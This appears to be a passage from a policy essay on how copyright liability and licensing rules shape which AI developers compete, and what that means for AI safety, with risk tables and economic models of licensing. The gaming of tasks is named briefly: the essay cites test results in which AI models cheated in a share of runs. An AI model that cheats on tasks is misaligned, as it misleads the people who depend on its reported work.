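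Some rules could keep a leading developer from becoming indispensable. Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The developer might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, which would limit its lead. Both measures would spread dangerous capabilities more widely, making theft and misuse harder to prevent.

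Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be "probably net bad", but it stresses that this is very uncertain and that the quality of the rules matters more than the number of projects. This view rests partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely has a stronger reason to accept concentrated power in return for a slower race.

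## Which developers liability removes, and the effect on safety

Even someone who would accept concentrated power in return for a slower race should care which developers drop out. Suppose five companies develop frontier AI. Three are careful, and each has a 2% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic. Two are careless, and each has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the total risk depends heavily on which ones leave.

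| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 24% |
| A careless company leaves | 15% |
| A careful company leaves | 22% |
| A careless company replaces a careful one | 30% |

Losing a careless developer lowers the risk about five times as much as losing a careful one. If a careless developer replaces a careful one, the risk rises even though the number of developers stays the same.

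Copyright damages depend mainly on how many registered works a developer copied, not on how carefully it handles dangerous systems. Whether the developer survives them depends on how much money it has, when it started, what it has published about its data and where it keeps its assets. A developer could owe billions of dollars for training a music generator on every popular song, even if the system endangers no one's life. Damages might be very small for a model that can break into computer networks, if its developer trained it on out-of-copyright text and exercises it wrote itself.

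Anthropic's record is a reason not to treat copyright compliance as a measure of safety. The company downloaded over seven million pirated books, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 model cheated in only 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests, one of the lower rates. This is evidence from one company and one kind of test, so companies that download pirated books might still be more likely to take other risks, such as skipping safety tests.

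### Early entrants

Liability has not forced out the companies that trained their first models before any court had ruled on training with copyrighted work. Anthropic settled its case, Meta won a ruling on training, and both continued to develop models.

A court could in principle order a developer to destroy a model as well as pay damages. In its 2023 complaint, The New York Times asked for the destruction of any OpenAI or Microsoft model that incorporates its articles. But the models it named were obsolete by 2026, and they had already helped OpenAI win customers and investors. A company with billions of dollars could also train a replacement on material it has since bought. A destruction order would do more damage to a developer with only one model and no money to train another.

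### Late entrants

Newer companies are more exposed to liability, but none is known to have given up on a frontier model because of copyright. The companies that closed while facing suits over training data, such as Ross Intelligence, made specialised products.

Lovo, a Berkeley company that sold computer-generated voice-overs, filed for bankruptcy in 2026. Voice actors were suing it for training on their voices without proper permission, and a New York judge halted their case because of the filing, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports. The Miami Herald attributes the bankruptcy to the lawsuit, though other factors may have contributed. Lovo filed under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells the company's assets, so its software may get a new owner.

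Removing Ross and Lovo did almost nothing to reduce the dangers that worry advocates of a smaller field. Fraudsters can misuse a cloned voice, but neither Ross's legal search engine nor Lovo's voice generator could design a pathogen or escape human control.

An earlier licensing requirement might have excluded Anthropic, a more important company. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety, founded it in 2021, and it raised $124 million that May. At the price HarperCollins later charged, a three-year licence for the 482,000 books in *Bartz* would have cost nearly twenty times that amount. Even at a tenth of that price, the licence would have cost about twice what Anthropic had raised. Under a rule like Judge Alsup's, Anthropic could have bought and scanned the same books for about $24 million.

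Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, would have met a licensing requirement more easily than Anthropic. Musk was far richer than Anthropic's founders, and he already owned X, which had a huge collection of users' posts. In Gray Swan's tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. A licensing requirement could therefore have kept out Anthropic, which had the better test result, while letting in xAI.

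Cheating on ordinary tasks is only one hazard, and some critics think Anthropic made the AI race more dangerous by joining it. In their view, excluding Anthropic might have been worthwhile. But a licensing requirement would have excluded Anthropic because it couldn't afford the licenses, and would also have excluded a more careful company with as little money.

### Open and academic developers

Some developers publish their training data as well as their models, so copyright owners can see what they copied. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile at the end of 2020. It included Books3, a collection of pirated books that Anthropic also downloaded. The Pile became central to the authors' complaint in *Kadrey*, and its original download address had stopped working by September 2023, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*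 (2024). Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* attributes the Pile's removal to pressure from copyright owners.

Liability delayed EleutherAI but did not stop it from developing models. The group and its partners spent two years assembling the Common Pile, the openly licensed collection used to train the Comma model. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that the developer of the Dutch language model GEITje withdrew it to avoid a legal dispute over its training text.

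Being poor gives a developer little protection here, despite Jing's argument that copyright owners leave poor defendants alone, because a complaint costs far less than a lawsuit. Someone who earns nothing from a model also has little reason to defend it. If keeping it online carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill, the expected cost is $1,000, with no revenue to offset it.

Universities face less risk under US law when they train a model. A court must waive statutory damages if a non-profit educational institution, library or archive copied a work in the reasonable belief that this was fair use. But the waiver covers making copies, not distributing them, so a university may lose this protection if it publishes the data to let others check its results.

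*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which came out of a meeting held by EleutherAI and Mozilla, points out that small companies, researchers and public institutions depend on open datasets to compete. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), people working on open AI systems named unclear data origins as a legal obstacle to releasing them under open licences.

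Losing open datasets harms safety research as well as competition. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether a developer can prevent a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant text before training. The filtering caused little loss of general ability, and the models resisted extensive later attempts to train the missing knowledge into them. Researchers need control of the training data to run an experiment like this, and downloading a finished model does not give them that control.

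Open developers can also release a harmful model that nobody can withdraw. But the developers that publish their training data are far behind the frontier, and the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models generally keep theirs private. Copyright liability therefore does much more to discourage developers from publishing data, which helps researchers, than from publishing weights, which criminals can use directly.

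### Developers beyond the reach of US courts

Liability largely spares developers such as DeepSeek, whose assets are outside the United States, but Chinese developers with large American businesses are still exposed. ByteDance, one such developer, paused its video generator Seedance 2.0 amid the copyright litigation, according to *What are some key AI copyright lawsuits currently peaking* (2026) by NBot, an automated news digest. This is weak evidence of why ByteDance acted.

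Some American commentators think this difference endangers national security. An article in Lawfare calls copyright suits an existential threat to leading American labs and describes the US lead over China as fragile. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. The government would order copyright owners to license their works for training on reasonable terms set by a single tribunal.

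*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the race model, a leader whose lead halves may also halve its precautions. But the lawsuits have cost the leading American developers money without delaying them. Anthropic paid its settlement without stopping its training. The Chinese exemption is a greater problem if liability stops new American companies from starting, because a foreign developer that owes nothing could take their place.

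### Training-data disclosure

Even a rich company takes a legal risk when it publishes a list of its training data. If disclosure raised a developer's chance of losing $1.5 billion by ten percentage points, publishing the list would have an expected cost of $150 million, and the developer would gain little beyond researchers' goodwill.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) warned that fear of legal risk, especially over copyright, may discourage developers from disclosing their training data. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that legal uncertainty had already discouraged transparency and made it harder for outsiders to do safety research.

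The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), puts more weight on other motives for secrecy. It says companies have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but that secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. The two editions' accounts are compatible, because a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to hide what it copied.

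EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* argues that lawsuits have not meaningfully changed where developers get their data but have made them much more secretive. It compares models from 2020 to 2022 with later ones, and reports that researchers at some companies said lawsuits were the reason they could not publish their work on data. The timing alone proves little, because commercial competition also intensified after ChatGPT appeared. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training in March 2023, it cited competition and safety.

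Meta provides more direct evidence. The company had named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and book authors sued the company in July 2023. An internal email, later made public in *Kadrey*, ruled out publicly disclosing that Meta had trained on Library Genesis.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, exposed that email and the details of Anthropic's pirated library. Copyright owners often have no other way to find out what a developer copied. In a survey for the British government, 22% of artists reported that developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

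Discovery helps safety researchers much less. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in 2021, but the public learned the details only in 2025, by which time the company had replaced its early models several times. OpenAI let the authors' lawyers inspect its training data in a secure room, on computers without internet access, so outside researchers learned nothing from the inspection. Copyright lawyers also look for copied books, not for dangerous material such as instructions for making nerve agents. Many cases settle before the parties have to reveal much, and Lovo's bankruptcy halted the actors' suit.

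Safety researchers need to know whether developers removed dangerous material before training and how well the filters worked. EleutherAI complained in June 2025 that none of the companies warning about their models' dangerous knowledge had disclosed any such filtering. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic both described work on filtering out weapons-related text, but neither published the full training data, so outsiders still could not check the results.

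Disclosure laws have not filled this gap. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes such statements as too vague to be useful to creators, and they are no more useful to someone checking the data for dangerous biological information.

### Lawsuits as a brake on AI

Some people have supported copyright claims in order to slow AI development. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, an early post on an online forum about AI safety, suggested funding artists' suits against OpenAI, as the investor Peter Thiel funded a lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. A precedent requiring licences would leave developers with less data and therefore weaker models, giving safety researchers more time. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also lists a ban on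 training on copyrighted material among measures that would slow progress towards superintelligence.

The best argument for this strategy is that copyright law already exists. Artists and publishers have their own reasons to sue, whatever they think about the risks of advanced AI. Environmental groups have used a similar tactic against coal plants, supporting whatever legal challenge was available.

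Critics of the forum post argued that a licensing requirement would favour giant companies and countries with little respect for law. One also feared that developers would turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and needs less human writing. This critic thought such systems would be less benign than models that learn mainly by imitating human text. In a reply to *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines*, another critic argued that the suits might slightly speed AI up by making simulated data a higher priority. The critic compared AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from human games, with its stronger successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself.

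A computer can generate unlimited games of Go and determine who won each one. Most human knowledge has no rules that allow this, but a computer can check many answers in programming and mathematics, and developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in both. Copyright liability would therefore do least to slow some of the skills that matter most for hacking and for automating AI research.

Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are too slow for AI and that their delay is already shaping the outcome. OpenAI, for example, has trained several generations of models while waiting for Judge Stein's ruling on fair use.

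### What one company's delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks gives a rough idea of how much slowing one developer affects safety. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland works with, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. By the group's estimate, each day of delayed training postpones those capabilities by one to two hours.

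The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when somebody develops a dangerous system.

Lifland expects a longer delay from a compulsory wait before a new model can help to improve its successors. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland favours an even longer slowdown.

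A lawsuit that delayed one developer's training by six weeks would presumably achieve as little as Anthropic's delay did. Damages might not delay a rich company at all. Copyright owners could slow the whole American industry only if they won a ruling that stopped many developers at once, for example by barring them from selling models trained on unlicensed works. Nobody can plan safety work around such a ruling, because its timing would depend on judges and appeals. The developers could also end the delay by paying the owners, even if their models were no safer.

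### Rules aimed at danger

Safety rules apply to a developer because of what its system can or might do. PauseAI's main proposal would require official approval to train a model above a certain size, and would allow its release only after independent tests had found no dangerous capabilities. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill, not yet law, that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set up a process for reviewing models. Amodei's milder proposals include compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports both.

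If safety tests were mandatory, a developer whose model failed would have to change it or keep it off the market, whereas one that infringes copyright can usually resolve the claim by paying. The tests would also cover developers that had licensed all their training data. Requiring approval before training could prevent some harm, while copyright damages come years after the copying.

Testing is also expensive, and a small company would find the cost harder to bear. Exempting models below a computing threshold would help small companies, but such thresholds are becoming less reliable, because developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

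Danger is also much harder to measure than copying. A court can count the books in a pirated library, but scientists cannot yet reliably estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Lifland accepts that officials with the power to block models would have to make contested judgments, but prefers this to leaving the decision to companies. Copyright owners can already sue, while most of these rules were still proposals in December 2026.

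Copyright liability can make safety rules less effective. A developer that tells an inspector what it trained on may create a document that copyright owners can later demand in court. The developer therefore has a reason to keep poor records and reveal as little as possible. US aviation law deals with a similar conflict by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in suits for damages. Legislators could protect AI inspectors' reports in the same way, as long as copyright owners could still get the underlying records through discovery.

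## How other legal rules would change who can compete

Governments could charge AI developers a share of their revenue to pay creators, and exempt small developers so that the fee doesn't shut new companies out of frontier AI. If four developers each took in $20 billion a year and six others each took in $100 million, a 2.5% fee would raise about $2 billion a year for creators. Exempting the six small developers would cost creators $15 million, or less than 1% of the total.

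### Six rules compared

| Rule | Fixed cost | Cost that grows with revenue | Legal uncertainty left | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exception | Collecting and cleaning data | None | Claims over output | All developers |
| Exception with opt-out | Also tracking opt-outs | None, unless a licence for withheld works charges it | Whether an opt-out is valid | Developers, and owners able to sell what they withhold |
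| Individual licensing | High: finding owners and negotiating | Depends on each contract | Works with untraceable owners | Large owners and rich developers |
| Voluntary collective licensing | Lower: one negotiation and any minimum fee | Depends on the licensing body | Owners who have not joined | Members, and small developers if the price is fair |
| Statutory licence with a fee tied to revenue | Keeping and reporting accounts | A set share | What counts as revenue | Creators and entrants |
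| Damages cap for small developers | Legal defence | The cap rises with the company | Whether training is lawful | Small developers |

A full copyright exception for AI training is the cheapest rule for an entrant, but creators receive nothing under it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive instead lets owners opt out of commercial data mining. An owner that opts out can still sell developers the right to train on its works, so a rich developer may end up with more to train on than a poor one. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites evidence that a few large owners, such as stock-photo websites, make most use of opt-outs.

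Under a statutory licence, copyright owners cannot refuse to let developers train on their work, and if the fee is a share of revenue, a start-up owes nothing until it has sales. But it is hard to decide which revenue to count. Google can use its models in search and earn the money from advertising, while a start-up that sells subscriptions has to report all its sales as AI revenue. A badly drafted fee could therefore fall hardest on the start-ups it was meant to help. The law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun have proposed a related scheme, which Sag describes as an opt-out combined with a levy on AI providers.

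The EU's AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower for small companies and whichever is higher for large ones. Suppose US copyright law similarly capped a small developer's damages at 4% of annual revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that copied the 482,000 books in *Bartz* would owe at most $4 million, instead of at least $362 million. Few copyright owners would spend $10 million on a lawsuit to collect that, so in practice the cap would be close to an exemption.

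A cap on damages would probably not have saved Ross Intelligence, which closed years before any court found it liable. A cap based on revenue would also have to count the parent company's revenue, or Google could train its models through a tiny subsidiary to get a lower cap.

### Fair use judged afterwards

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines what the law should do when there are too many works for developers and owners to negotiate over. Full copyright does better than no copyright when training would badly harm the people who made the works, but worse when the works matter a great deal to the quality of training. Gans shows that fair use, which courts apply after the fact, can produce a better expected result than either.

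Suppose, for example, that each of ten works would add $4 to the value of a model. Training on five of them would cost their owners $10 per work, and training on the other five would cost their owners nothing. A developer that needs permission but cannot negotiate uses none of the works, so nobody gains or loses. If it may use any work freely, it uses all ten, and society gains $40 but loses $50, a net loss of $10. If it expects a court to make it pay for any harm, it uses only the five harmless works, and society gains $20.

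Gans's result depends on developers being able to predict harm and courts being able to measure it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria ruled within two days of each other and disagreed about what counts as harm. Waiting for a court to decide is also much harder for an entrant than for OpenAI. Gans compares the rules by their effects on original content and the quality of training, not by how many developers survive, so his result does not show that fair use is the best rule for competition.

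### Payment over two periods

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, model what happens when developers run short of human work to train on. First, the most skilled people choose to create work unaided, those of middling skill use an AI tool, and the least skilled create nothing. The AI company then trains on the human work to improve its tool for a second period.

Letting developers train on people's work without paying benefits everyone if there is already plenty of older work to train on. But if older work is scarce or out of date, it can leave a developer with a worse model, because people who expect no payment create less. In that case, a government that cares mainly about AI progress should make developers pay more than a government that cares mainly about consumers should.

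Whether letting AI companies train on copyrighted work without paying helps AI development also depends on whether AI-made works get copyright protection. Strong protection makes AI tools more attractive, so fewer people produce the human work that the companies need for training, and free training makes that shortage worse. If protection is weak, free training still helps AI development even when data is scarce.

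There is some evidence that creators respond this way. Peukert cites studies of stock-photo platforms in which supply fell about 20% after a platform allowed AI training or began accepting AI-made pictures. He acknowledges that the studies cannot show whether lost income was the reason. Novelists and newspapers might also respond differently from people who upload photographs.

Yang and Zhang's model has only one AI company. To imitate competition, they assume the company offers users the best combination of quality and price it can without making a loss. The model can therefore show whether payment improves or worsens AI, but not whether payment keeps a second company out.

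### Peukert's ranking

Peukert also concentrates on the supply of new work. In his model, the value of AI to users is

*A* = *σ*^*γ* × *D* × *μ*^*m*.

*D* is the stock of existing works and *σ* is the share of them that developers may use. *μ* is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that go out of date, capped at 1. The exponents *γ* and *m* measure how much the value of AI depends on the collection being complete and up to date, respectively. If *γ* is 2, for example, losing a fifth of the works reduces the value of AI by 36%.

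He then adds up the gains to users, AI companies and creators, and subtracts the costs of administration and of producing the extra works. Most of his inputs come from US data.

| Rule | Creators' annual gain after costs | Total annual welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $0.003 billion | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | $32.2 billion | $84.6 billion |
| Full exception | None | $79.8 billion |
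| Exception with opt-out | None | $73.9 billion |
| Licensing market run to maximise creators' gain | $43.0 billion | $63.6 billion |

The statutory licence ranks first because a regulator sets the fee just high enough to pay for the new works that AI needs. Creators might prefer to negotiate, because they spend nearly all of the roughly $2.2 billion they receive on producing those works. The opt-out does worse than a full exception because it removes works from training without paying for any new ones.

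Peukert represents competition by a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect competition. His results imply a value of almost 0.99. In a standard model of equal firms competing on quantity, three firms would give 0.75. The number stays the same whatever the fee, so in his model no developer leaves the market because it cannot pay.

That omission matters because the fees he considers are large enough to greatly reduce the number of firms. Under his statutory licence, creators receive about half of AI companies' revenue, and in the free-entry model a fee that large would reduce the number of firms from ten to about seven. In his licensing market with equal bargaining power, creators receive about 96% of revenue, which would leave only two firms. Taking entry into account would therefore strengthen the case for a statutory licence over individual bargaining but weaken the case for it over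 a full exception.

The fee would probably be a much smaller share of sales today than in Peukert's model, which uses an estimated $7 billion for the AI industry's annual US revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone has since reached $81 billion, and the $2.2 billion that creators receive in the model is less than 3% of that. If the cost of producing new works has grown much more slowly than AI revenue, a statutory fee need not deter many entrants.

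Peukert stresses that his figures are illustrations, not policy advice. He recommends setting the fee slightly too high rather than too low, because too low a fee leaves useful works unmade, while a small excess does little damage. This argument is less convincing once developers can leave the market. He also wants strong competition enforcement alongside the licence, because the same fee harms users more when few companies sell AI.

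### Whether one licence could cover everything

*Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) argues that collecting societies are uniquely equipped to help copyright owners earn money from AI. The paper is on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences.

The Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson, who published an assessment of collective licensing's feasibility in 2026, has been more sceptical. Her conference talk *Generative AI* (2025) discussed collective licensing as a possible compromise, but an earlier article of hers raised many objections. Stephens's *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* lists some of them. Generative AI uses every kind of content, so the licence would have to be extremely broad. The parties would also have to agree whether a fee covers only one training run or all later ones too, and the scheme would be difficult and expensive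 to run.

A fee tied to revenue avoids the argument about training runs, but a licensing body would still have to divide the money. If it shared $2.2 billion equally across 15 trillion tokens of text, a book of 100,000 tokens would earn about $15. HarperCollins charged Microsoft $5,000 per book. Authors who can get anything close to that price have good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, and developers would be left with the least valuable books.

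A single licensing body might also overcharge, which is more likely if developers can choose between owners' works than if they need all of them. Suppose developers would buy 100 licences if the combined price were zero, and one fewer for each dollar it rises. If they need the catalogues of two record labels and each label sets its own price, the combined price comes to about $67, because each label ignores the sales the other loses when the combined price rises. A joint body would charge $50 for both. But if two newspapers are interchangeable for training, competition would push their prices towards zero, and a joint body would raise the price to $50.

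A joint seller is therefore more likely to help developers of music generators than developers of language models. Ownership in scientific publishing is already concentrated, and *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* (2026) argues that relying entirely on licences from a few large publishers could restrict models of scientific literature to a few rich institutions.

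Regulation can limit this power. Under an antitrust settlement with the US government, ASCAP has to license any user who asks, and a federal judge can set the fee if the two sides cannot agree. An AI licensing body could work under similar rules, though a start-up would need a temporary licence while the judge decided.

Creators also have a reason to want a joint seller. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI company with great buying power pays individual creators too little, and underpays the most original ones the most. The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to their contribution. If this analysis is right, a licensing rule that reduces the number of developers could eventually harm creators too, by leaving them with fewer buyers.

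Their solution assumes that the intermediary knows how much each creator contributes, which nobody can yet measure reliably. It also has the AI company pay a lump sum. This works well in a model without new entrants, but an entrant would struggle to pay it.

### When payment displaces creators

Paying creators for training data can also make them lose customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside AI-generated work. One of its examples is Shutterstock, which sells both human-made and AI-generated pictures.

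If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator stays only while her pictures sell well enough to cover her costs. If she leaves, the platform loses the right to train on her work, so it keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough to attract buyers. If the platform has to share its AI revenue, that income keeps her there. The platform can then charge more for creators' pictures, and customers switch to AI.

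Their formulas give the following results for the values they use as an illustration.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| AI's share of sales | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Stronger creator's share | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Weaker creator's share | 4.9% | 0% |

The weaker creator loses all her customers, but the platform pays her nearly 15 times as much as before. Both creators are better off and consumers are worse off. Whether this is an objection depends on whether the law is meant to protect creators' incomes or to keep people buying human work.

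The result applies best to companies that sell creators' work as well as AI. OpenAI, for example, does not set the price of novels, so it could not displace novelists in this way. Luo and colleagues also leave out competing platforms. A rival that kept creators' pictures cheap might win back some customers.

### Court review of settlements

Courts could protect entrants from some harmful deals without waiting for a new licensing system. Lemley and Noti-Victor propose that judges check settlements of intellectual property disputes, and settlements between competitors, for harm to absent rivals and the public. A judge who saw a risk could invite comments from anyone affected. For example, a copyright owner might settle with a developer by promising never to charge that developer's rivals less, and only outsiders would have a reason to object to that term.

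Judges already review class action settlements, as Judge Chin did in the Google Books case. But two companies can usually settle an ordinary lawsuit without a judge's approval, and many AI licences involve no lawsuit. Judges would therefore not review most of the deals that worry Lemley and Noti-Victor unless legislators extended review to cover them.

They also propose that companies disclose settlements to antitrust agencies or the public, just as drug companies must already report certain patent settlements to the FTC. Public prices would help a start-up judge whether an owner was overcharging it, but they could also help owners coordinate their prices, so confidential disclosure to the agencies may be safer.

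Lemley and Noti-Victor support exempting small companies from certain regulations for a limited time, because a start-up has less money for compliance staff and may not know that a rule exists. Their argument is about regulation in general. Applied to training data, a temporary exemption would postpone an entrant's costs until it had revenue.

### Proposals before governments

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. The White House considered training on copyrighted works lawful but left the decision to the courts. The framework also suggested that Congress let copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI developers without antitrust liability, but it did not specify when a developer needs a licence. If the courts rule that training is fair use, a group of owners would have little to sell except access to their works. If the courts rule that it is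 not, developers could face a powerful joint seller, and the framework did not propose a regulator to set the price.

*Using Past Legislation as a Template for Future AI Licensing Legislation* (Keeley, 2025) argues that Congress may need to enable collective or compulsory licences in some circumstances. Keeley helped negotiate a reform of the compulsory music licence as a congressional lawyer between 2004 and 2007, but Congress did not overhaul it until 2018. A statutory AI licence might therefore arrive too late for the companies now trying to reach the frontier.

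The European Parliament has favoured voluntary licensing over the statutory licence that Peukert recommended to it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 urged the European Commission to facilitate voluntary collective agreements and propose full transparency obligations. Courts would presume that a developer that did not meet those obligations had infringed copyright, unless it could prove otherwise. A large company can pay people to document every source, but a small one with incomplete records might lose a case over works it never used. The resolution is not binding, and the Commission planned to begin reviewing the copyright directive no earlier than June 2026.

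In October 2025, Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training and asked its advisory group to consider a paid collective licence. The reform was still contested in November 2026.

India has come closest to Peukert's preferred rule. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a compulsory licence for all lawfully accessed works, with no opt-out for copyright holders. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single collecting body, but only after commercialising their models. An entrant could therefore train before paying, as the leading American developers did, without risking a ruinous lawsuit.
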